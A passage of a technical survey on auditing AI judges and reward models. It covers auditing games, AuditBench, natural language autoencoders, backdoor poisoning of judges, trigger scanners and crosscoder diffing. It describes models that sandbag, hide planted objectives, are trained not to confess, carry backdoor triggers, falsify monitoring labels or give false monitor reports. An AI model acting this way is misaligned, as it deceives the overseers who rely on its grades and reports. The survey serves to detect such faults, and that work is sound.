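None of the games comes close to measuring a miss rate. An audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. If a model had a 10% chance of being a saboteur beforehand and the audit raised no false alarms, a clean result would lower that chance only to 6.5%. Repeating a game with the same people doesn't help, because they already know the answer. Anthropic adds that auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

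### Underperformance and misgrading

Of these faults, sandbagging is the closest to knowing misgrading. A sandbagging model can produce the right answer but gives a worse one, much as a judge that knowingly misgrades can recognise the better answer but names the other. If a red team trained a judge to imitate a weaker one, the judge's errors would look like honest mistakes, and comparing its verdicts with human labels would suggest only that it was not very good.

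A password that unlocks a judge's full ability could prove that the judge was able to grade better, but not that it registered its verdicts as wrong. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned only reflexes, and place them between models never trained to use their full ability and models that scheme. The probe readings suggest that Cedar represented something related to deception, but there is no such evidence for Oak.

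A judge might also give auditors less evidence. The sandbagging game used tasks with clear correct answers, while judges often grade essays or advice, where it is harder to say that a verdict is wrong. A judge that outputs only a letter gives auditors no reasoning to check for deliberate mistakes.

None of the three games audited a model in the role of judge. The hidden-objective model tried to exploit judges, the sandbagging models took tests, and the saboteurs mostly wrote code. The closest case was a transcript from the saboteur game in which one of the two benign models acted as a monitor and gave a clearly false and misleading report.

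## Automated audits repeated over many models

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run it many times and report a success rate. They can also give it an extra tool and check whether the rate goes up.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic tested three agents on models with planted faults. The first, an investigator, could chat with a model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The investigator asked the model for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

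Anthropic gave the investigator agent the hidden-objective game that three of four human teams had won, and reports that single runs succeeded 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time. If Anthropic combined more than four, either the runs tended to fail in the same way or the combining step lost some correct answers. The agent may also do worse on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic used this same game to develop it.

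The second agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names in advance. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and the failures mostly involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This agent would suit someone who already suspects, for example, that a judge favours longer answers. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything worrying. According to Anthropic, it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

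### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many faults instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, which plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. For each behaviour they made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour by training the model either on 40,000 invented documents that described it or on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They report that the models trained on documents then confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and the models trained on demonstrations on about 9%. The weaker training against confession used replies edited to remove the confessions, and the stronger training also penalised the original confessions.

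The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which was told that every target had a planted behaviour. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted up to ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the guesses with the true behaviour and counted the run as a success if any of them described it. The researchers ran 16 audits of each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

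| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Target continues a reply that the auditor began, generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

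The three best tools are all black-box. A model that does not disclose hidden information when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it generates something else, such as plain text or a user's message. The methods helped only when a second model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

The best tool succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but its results differed greatly depending on how the models were trained. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Models trained on documents probably tend to reproduce them when continuing raw text. A judge that learned a bias from thousands of graded examples may never have seen a description of that bias, so the 31% figure seems more relevant to judges.

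### White-box tools on easy and hard targets

AuditBench includes five white-box tools. Two steer the target's activations, and a third is a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the logit lens, applies the target's output step to an earlier layer to see which words would be most likely at that point. The fifth is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

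| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Steering towards honesty did badly everywhere, which lowers these averages. The other four tools alone average about 51% on the easiest models. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the most useful, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

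Average success across all the tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who had validated white-box tools only on the easiest type would have expected them to help on the hardest type too. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type most resembles a future model whose fault nobody planted. They warn that all of their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, readable part of a model's activations.

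The large number of runs makes the agent's success rate on each model fairly precise, but there are only 14 behaviours, and they differ greatly in difficulty. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64. More runs on these models would not show how well the agent would identify a fifteenth behaviour.

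AuditBench also has no fault-free models, so its results give no false-alarm rate. A failed run usually ends with a list of wrong guesses rather than a clean report, so it is hard to tell how often this agent would pass a faulty judge if it could conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Two behaviours that chat alone rarely exposed

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

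This is a success for sparse autoencoders, but other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded 14 times out of 16 with activation oracles, and 15 times with each of two of the black-box tools with generated prompts. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the filter that selects which features the agent sees.

In Contextual Optimism, the behaviour most like a biased judge's, the target model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. But when the agent had the target write the user's messages, it repeatedly wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on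 another.

The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle probably failed here because they read activations only on 50 fixed, general prompts. The agent could use the two steering tools with any question it asked, but it probably had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic.

### Why useful evidence did not lead to the right answer

The tool-to-agent gap, in which good evidence from a tool does not help the agent, arose partly because the agent hardly used the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway.

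Some tools distracted the auditing agent. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made a target confess to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

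A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might avoid many of these mistakes, so the choice of agent may partly explain the poor results for white-box tools. But a sparse autoencoder's output is also long and noisy, and the researchers had to filter it in several stages before the agent could use it.

Automated auditing also found a fault that nobody had planted. An AI model scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unexpected behaviour and flagged that some target models continued past the end of their answer and invented a reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger training against confession. The researchers traced the fault to a mistake in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. This fault was blatant, and a slight preference in a judge's verdicts would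 be much harder to notice.

### Translating activations into text

A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a list of features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a short description in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two extra copies of the model under study:

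1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers save its activations h at one token in a middle or later layer.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to reproduce the original activations. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

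Nobody knows what an activation really means, so the researchers cannot grade a description directly. But if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description alone, the description must contain much of the same information. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

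FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

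### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

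In another case, the model acted like a judge whose verdict differs from the evidence in front of it. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method that traces how features influence an output supported this.

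The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. If a description mentioned deception just as our judge printed B, an auditor would also have to decide which of these it indicated.

NLAs also suggested that the model recognised tests more often than its output showed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model's output never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. They use these figures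 to compare tests, not to estimate the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

Measuring test awareness with an NLA might help an auditor notice when a judge grades carefully because it is being tested. But the measure can miss obvious cases. On a blackmail test, the NLA showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from a very long response.

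### Playing the hidden-objective game with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the paper that described this auditing game. Audits by AI can also fail to be blind, if the auditor's training data includes the answer.

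Without access to the target's training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's output described this as a known bias of reward models. The researchers had trained the NLA only on general text. A sparse autoencoder trained the same way had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

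This result is better evidence for interpretability than the earlier human game, where the successful teams had searched the training data. But the researchers still benefited from hindsight, because they trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar judge would not know which layer to choose.

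NLAs were less useful when the agent could easily find documents that revealed the answer. When it could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it usually found them quickly and an NLA did not help. An NLA did help when the agent could search all the training data, where it looked mainly in the later stages. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of separate habits the agent found in either case. The 12% to 15% figures are not comparable with the 13% from 2025 because the auditor and its setup were different.

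### Whether the descriptions are faithful

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text did not mention. Broad themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

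An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and those are the ones that matter for determining whether a judge knowingly misgraded an answer. The verbaliser is a full language model and might infer something that the activation does not contain. If it produces "48 is wrong" just before our judge prints B, that judgment may have been in the activation, or the verbaliser may have recovered the numbers from the activation and worked out the error itself.

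Editing an NLA's description can provide some causal evidence. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. This suggests the description captured something that influenced the answer. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

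Activation oracles are more direct, because an auditor can ask them questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2026) introduced the name. To train an oracle, researchers need activations and a question about them whose answer they already know. For example, they can instruct a model to discuss quantum paradoxes, save activations from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to identify the topic.

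An oracle can also guess from the question. If an auditor asks whether our judge thinks B is wrong, the oracle can give a plausible answer without reading much from the activation. An NLA is not given a question, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to what appears in its output. They also found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted their oracles' scores by around 10%, and that the oracles made up confident explanations. AuditBench did not test NLAs, and nobody seems to have compared them with oracles in the same auditing game.

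Both methods may miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe. This matters less for a judge that outputs one letter, because the auditor may need to read only a few positions.

### AI models that score the audits

These experiments depend on AI judges as well as AI auditors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided which AuditBench runs had succeeded, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports in the NLA game, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the NLA's claims against the text. Auditing a judge with these methods therefore means relying partly on other judges, which may have faults of their own.

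Scoring an audit is easier than performing one, because the scorer knows what the researchers planted. Small scoring errors can still add up. If a scorer had a 1% chance of accepting each wrong guess, a failed run of ten guesses would have a 9.6% chance of counting as a success. A true success rate of 30% would then be measured as about 37%.

People can check an AI grader's scores by grading a sample by hand. Two of the researchers graded 186 NLA descriptions for signs that the model recognised a test, and the AI grader's scores matched theirs 97% of the time. For the auditing game, they hand-graded 22 reports and adjusted the grader's instructions until its scores matched their own, so those reports can't also serve as an independent test of the grader. The researchers had also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from a model's internals. This seems reasonable, but an NLA supplies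 that kind of evidence, so the size of its advantage may depend on the rule.

Graders may be dishonest as well as careless. Treutlein and colleagues used an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benign model that had given a false report as a monitor, to measure how often their saboteurs committed sabotage. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of misconduct by frontier models from several developers, including falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

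An auditor from the same model family as the judge might also share its biases. If a Claude judge favours answers written in Claude's style, for example, a Claude auditor might have the same preference and fail to flag the biased verdicts. Using auditors and scorers from other developers would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may still share some biases.

A person can test a reported fault without another AI model, so this dependence on other judges matters most when an agent finds no faults.

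## Judges and reward models with planted faults

None of the auditing games involved a faulty judge, but researchers can make one by corrupting its training data. Such a judge is a good test for an audit because the researchers know what the fault is, the fault concerns grading itself, and they can check for false alarms by also auditing a judge trained on the same data without the corruption.

### What poisoned data does to a judge

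In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges a backdoor. They put a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", into some of the answers in the judges' training data and gave those answers the highest score. They also trained a chat model to include the trigger in everything it wrote, so that the judges would favour that model.

The paper reports that the favoured model's score tripled when 1% of the training data was poisoned, but its detailed results show a rise from 2.03 to 4.54 out of 5, which is little more than double. With 10% poisoned, a document ranker put the poisoned document first 97% of the time, against 0.7% in the clean comparison. A toxicity judge passed toxic prompts 89% of the time according to the paper's summary, or 82.9% according to its detailed results. It had already passed 45.0% of them before the poisoning.

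Comparing grades on ordinary answers would not have exposed the backdoor. One judge's scores matched those of GPT-4o-mini 42.5% of the time before the poisoning and 45.0% afterwards. On answers with the trigger, the average score it gave rose from 1.51 to 4.90.

These large effects are for an attacker who can choose which training examples to poison and what scores they get. When the attacker could only plant text for others to collect and grade, the share of top scores rose from 0% to 1.25%.

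A corrupted reward model can also pass its fault on to the models it trains. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack in which an annotator flips preference labels. The chat model that learns from these labels writes unusually long answers whenever a prompt starts with a certain word.

### Removing a fault without detecting it

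Tong and colleagues found a repair that needs little compute, which was to merge two poisoned judges by averaging their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). One judge scored single answers and the other compared pairs. For single answers, the share of triggered answers that got the top score fell from 93.8% to 0%. For pairs, the merged judge still preferred the triggered answer 58.8% of the time, down from 95.0% but far above the 22.5% before any poisoning. They write in the paper's summary that merging brings the effect close to zero, but this is true only for single answers.

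A developer can't learn from merging whether the judge had a backdoor or which of its past verdicts to discard. Tong and colleagues could measure how well merging removed the backdoor because they knew the trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger could not tell whether the merge had left an effect of 0% or 58.8%.

Their attempts to detect the triggers went badly. One test looked for words that abruptly changed the judge's activations. It found none of the "cf" triggers and flagged 20% of inputs that had no trigger. Another looked for improbable words and flagged most inputs with a trigger and most without.

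In a third test, a language model checked whether the judge's written feedback contradicted its score. The model flagged 26.25% of the inputs with "cf" and 77.5% of those without a trigger. The published prompt may explain this odd result. Its instructions are to answer "yes" if the feedback and score conflict, but its worked examples answer "yes" when they agree. If the model followed the examples, reversing its answers would give 73.75% and 22.5%, and this simple black-box test would be the best of the three.

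Screening the training data is not an easy substitute. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested such screening on preference data for reward models that grade images. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, detectors based on the reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs.

### Why spot checks miss a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, and a developer checks 3,000 random gradings by hand. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is:

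1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%

Raising this to 95% would take about 30,000 gradings. The developer would also have to notice the fault. If the judge gets 10% of ordinary gradings wrong, the 3,000 gradings include about 300 errors, and one more caused by the fault would not stand out.

An attacker can make a planted fault harder to detect by limiting where its trigger appears. In *BadJudge*, the favoured model used the trigger in every answer, so checking the judge's scores for that model would have revealed the fault. But a test set collected before that model's release would contain no triggers.

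This is the main argument for looking inside a judge, but an auditor who reads activations on the same 3,000 inputs has the same 26% chance of encountering the trigger. A white-box tool can improve on that chance only if it recovers the trigger from the weights, reacts to inputs that resemble the trigger, or runs on every grading once the judge is in use.

### Searching for triggers from the inside

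*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an early contest to find triggers in five chat models. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the feedback data for each model so that a secret string made the model comply with harmful requests. Entrants knew that a string existed and what it did, and they had a sound reward model to score their guesses.

The two best entries compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. Tokens whose numbers differed most between models were likely to belong to a trigger. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed the candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. The runner-up found one trigger exactly. The organisers point out that auditors will rarely have several sibling models to compare. None of the 12 valid entries relied solely on mechanistic interpretability.

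Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor a description of the bad behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it works in three steps:

1. The auditor prompts the model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a chat, which can make it reproduce fragments of the poisoned data.
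2. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. It ranks the strings by their effects on the model. A real trigger tends to capture the model's attention whatever else the prompt contains, and to make the output much less random.

The trade publication AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed response to the trigger, a miss rate of about 12%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If a model had a 10% chance of having this kind of backdoor, a clean scan would lower the chance to about 1.3%. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because a scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5.5% of the time.

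These figures may not hold for judges. A reward model that outputs only a number can't reproduce its training data as text. A judge's verdict may be nearly certain even without a trigger, as Xu found, so a drop in randomness would be hard to detect. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and *ToxScreen* (2026) adds that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase. A judge that favours one company's writing style would have no such phrase.

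Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for inputs near the trigger instead. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and measure the difference that remains:

s(x) = Σ ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖

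Here h(x) is the suspect's activations for prompt x in one layer, h′(x) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all layers. The reference model is trained to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but is never trained on the trigger, so the difference should be large where the suspect does something unusual. One suspect quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter in general ranked first out of 518 groups, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that triggered the behaviour.

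Something will rank first even when the model is sound, so Haselhorst and colleagues treat the result as a lead for a person to investigate. The method also helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts. They found that training the suspect model to evade detection weakened the backdoor, but a weakened backdoor may be enough for someone who wants to tilt a leaderboard. In one version, the trigger still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place.

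The probes Anthropic built from simple contrasts are better suited to continuous monitoring. On "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training, they reached an AUROC above 0.99 with no information about the trigger. But they can respond only when the trigger is in the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as different problems.

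A developer could run such a probe on every verdict, but false alarms are a problem when triggers are rare. If the probe flagged 1% of ordinary gradings and the trigger occurred once in 10,000, reviewers would see about 100 false alarms for each real case. Choosing the threshold is also difficult. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) reports a different activation-based detector that was 97–100% accurate on one backdoor benchmark. It reached 78.8–86.1% on Anthropic's sleeper-agent data, but only with a much tighter threshold, which an auditor without triggered examples would not know to choose.

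### The closest studies of corrupted judges

*SAFER* (2025) observed that most studies of poisoned preference data had demonstrated attacks without systematically exploring detection or repair. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the internals of a poisoned reward model. The model's developers had poisoned 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reversed its preferences. The researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish triggered pairs from ordinary ones, one using the model's raw activations and the other using features from a sparse autoencoder. On a harmlessness dataset, the classifier using raw activations was 54.3% accurate and the one using features was 92.7% accurate. On a truthfulness dataset, the figures were 88.7% and 99.3%.

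This shows that sparse features can make a backdoor's effect easier to recognise, but the researchers trained the classifiers on triggered pairs. An auditor with those pairs could simply have noticed that they all contained "SUDO".

The features also helped repair the model. Suppressing those the trigger activated most restored the correct preference in 95.1% of triggered pairs on the harmlessness data, and the model kept its correct preference in 95.6% of ordinary pairs. This may not work for every backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studied language models that switched to French or German after a trigger, found that features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour.

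| Work | Model under audit | Did the auditor know the trigger? | Was there a clean reference model? | Did the method use internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, activation test | Judge | No, but the test inputs contained it | No | Yes |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Reward model | Yes, through labelled examples | No | Yes |
| Rando and colleagues, two best entries | Chat models | No, but entrants knew its effect | No, but there were four poisoned siblings | Yes |
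| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models | No | No | Yes |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Chat models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, probes | Sleeper agents | No, but the test inputs contained it | No | Yes |

Nobody seems to have published a blind white-box audit of a corrupted judge. In such an audit, the auditor would have to identify the corrupted judges in a mixture of sound and corrupted ones, without triggered examples or a description of the fault.

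### How a backdoor differs from a goal that arose in training

Even a successful audit of that kind would not show whether the same tools could find a hidden objective nobody planted. An attacker who plants a backdoor repeats a trigger in the training data, and the scanner uses the traces this leaves. A preference learned from slightly skewed labels may leave no trigger string to find.

A backdoor also acts only under a narrow condition, while a goal may affect many ordinary verdicts. The goal could therefore be easier to notice from behaviour but harder to find by matching activations. If the judge's preference for a company influences its activations on ordinary inputs, the reference model learns to imitate that influence too, and the difference between the two models disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues say that behaviour without a narrow condition is outside their method's scope.

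Their results were weakest on the models closest to this situation, two released Chinese models that they tested for political censorship they had not planted. The signal was modest for Qwen2.5-7B, and for DeepSeek-7B neither of the two relevant groups of prompts ranked in the top ten. Two models are too few to show that faults from ordinary training are harder to detect, but these results are a reason not to assume that success on planted backdoors will carry over to them.

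A planted backdoor can also be harder to find than a natural fault, because an attacker can choose an arbitrary trigger and design the backdoor to resist inspection. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof that no efficient test can find such a backdoor in one simple class of models, given a standard kind of cryptographic assumption.

### A test closer to knowing misgrading

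A backdoored judge may not assess triggered answers at all, so a test for whether a judge knowingly misgrades needs one that has been shown to recognise the better answer in the cases it gets wrong.

On the shirt question, researchers could let the judge choose B and then ask what two of the shirts would cost at full price. A judge that answers 100 dollars has used the correct price of 50, although it has just endorsed 48. One that answers 96 may believe B's mistake. As with Xu's follow-up questions, researchers would also want evidence from the original grading, such as private reasoning that contains the right price.

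The set of judges should include some that give the same wrong verdict for different reasons. Researchers could train one to believe that B's method of reversing a discount is correct, another to prefer longer answers, and a third to choose B whenever a trigger appears. They would also need copies without planted faults, given a similar amount of extra training, so that an auditor could not identify the faulty judges just by finding signs of fine-tuning.

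The judges should also misgrade for different reasons. One might favour a company, another might avoid a verdict that would lead to another model's shutdown, and a third might reward answers that flatter the user. An auditing tool that worked only on faults that depend on a fixed word would then have a high miss rate on the other judges. Researchers would have to repeat the check on full-price shirts after all the training was finished, because training a judge to endorse wrong answers might also teach it to believe them.

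## Comparing a judge with the model it was fine-tuned from

A developer who fine-tunes a judge starts with a language model that can already read, calculate and follow instructions. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so it probably changes only a small part of what the model does. An auditor who already understood the starting model would need to examine only that part. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares this to reviewing the lines that changed between two versions of a program instead of rereading all of it.

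Researchers call this approach model diffing, and it suits reward models and other fine-tuned judges. A chat model that is only prompted to grade has the same weights as before, so there is nothing to compare. An auditor could still compare the chat model with its pretrained base model, but would then have to sort through everything the chat model learned about conversation.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

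A crosscoder applies a sparse autoencoder to both models together, in four steps:

1. Both models read the same text x, and the auditor saves their activations from one layer, h_start(x) and h_judge(x).
2. An encoder turns the two lists of activations into one shared code. The code has a number f_j(x) for each feature j, and nearly all of these numbers are zero.
3. Two decoders rebuild the activations from the code. Each feature has one direction for the starting model and another for the judge.
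4. Training reduces the errors in both reconstructions while keeping the code sparse.

The reconstructions are:

ĥ_start(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j^start + b_start

ĥ_judge(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j^judge + b_judge

Here d_j is the direction for feature j, and b is a constant. Both models share the code, so the lengths of the two directions show how strongly a feature contributes to each model. The relative decoder norm puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

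Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j^judge‖ − ‖d_j^start‖) / max(‖d_j^judge‖, ‖d_j^start‖))

Suppose one feature is active when an answer flatters the grader. Its activation is 1 for a polite compliment and 3 for gushing praise. Its direction is (0.3, 0.4) in the starting model, which has length 0.5, and (1.2, 1.6) in the judge, which has length 2. Gushing praise therefore adds (0.9, 1.2) to the starting model's activations and (3.6, 4.8) to the judge's. The relative norm is ½ · (1 + 1.5/2) = 0.875. Other lengths would give:

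| Length in the starting model | Length in the judge | Relative norm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Equally strong in both |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.875 | Four times as strong in the judge |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Only in the judge |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Only in the starting model |

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) counts a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model if its relative norm is at least 0.9, and as shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The flattery feature falls in neither group, so an auditor who looked only at judge-specific features would miss it, even though judge training had made it four times as strong.

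The relative norm also ignores direction. If the feature pointed along (2, 0) in the starting model and (0, 2) in the judge, its relative norm would be 0.5, although the two directions are at right angles. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares language models before and after training on preference data, also measures the angle and sorts shared features into those that training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

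### Shared features that look new

Early crosscoders had a more serious problem, which was that many features with a relative norm near 1 were not new at all. Minder and colleagues traced this to the method that kept the code sparse, an L1 penalty added to the training loss:

penalty = Σ_j f_j(x) · (‖d_j^start‖ + ‖d_j^judge‖)

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 1 and the flattery feature has an activation of 1 on the answers being considered. For the starting model, training minimises (0.5 − n)² + n over the direction's length n, which gives n = 0. For the judge, it minimises (2 − n)² + n, which gives n = 1.5. The relative norm is then exactly 1, so the auditor would conclude that judge training had created the feature, even though the starting model already had it.

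The other artifact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature in two. A shared feature with length 2 in each model adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the penalty when its activation is 1. A judge-only feature and a starting-model-only feature, each with length 2 and active on the same texts, also add 4 in total, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. In a crosscoder trained with this penalty, Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

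They developed a test for such features called latent scaling. For a supposedly judge-only feature, the auditor finds the multiple β of its direction that best fits the starting model's activations:

β_start = argmin_β Σ_x ‖β · f_j(x) · d_j^judge − h_start(x)‖²

The auditor then does the same for the judge and divides the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the judge, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For the flattery feature, β is 0.5/1.5 for the starting model and 2/1.5 for the judge, so the ratio is 0.25. This correctly shows that the feature is a quarter as strong in the starting model as in the judge.

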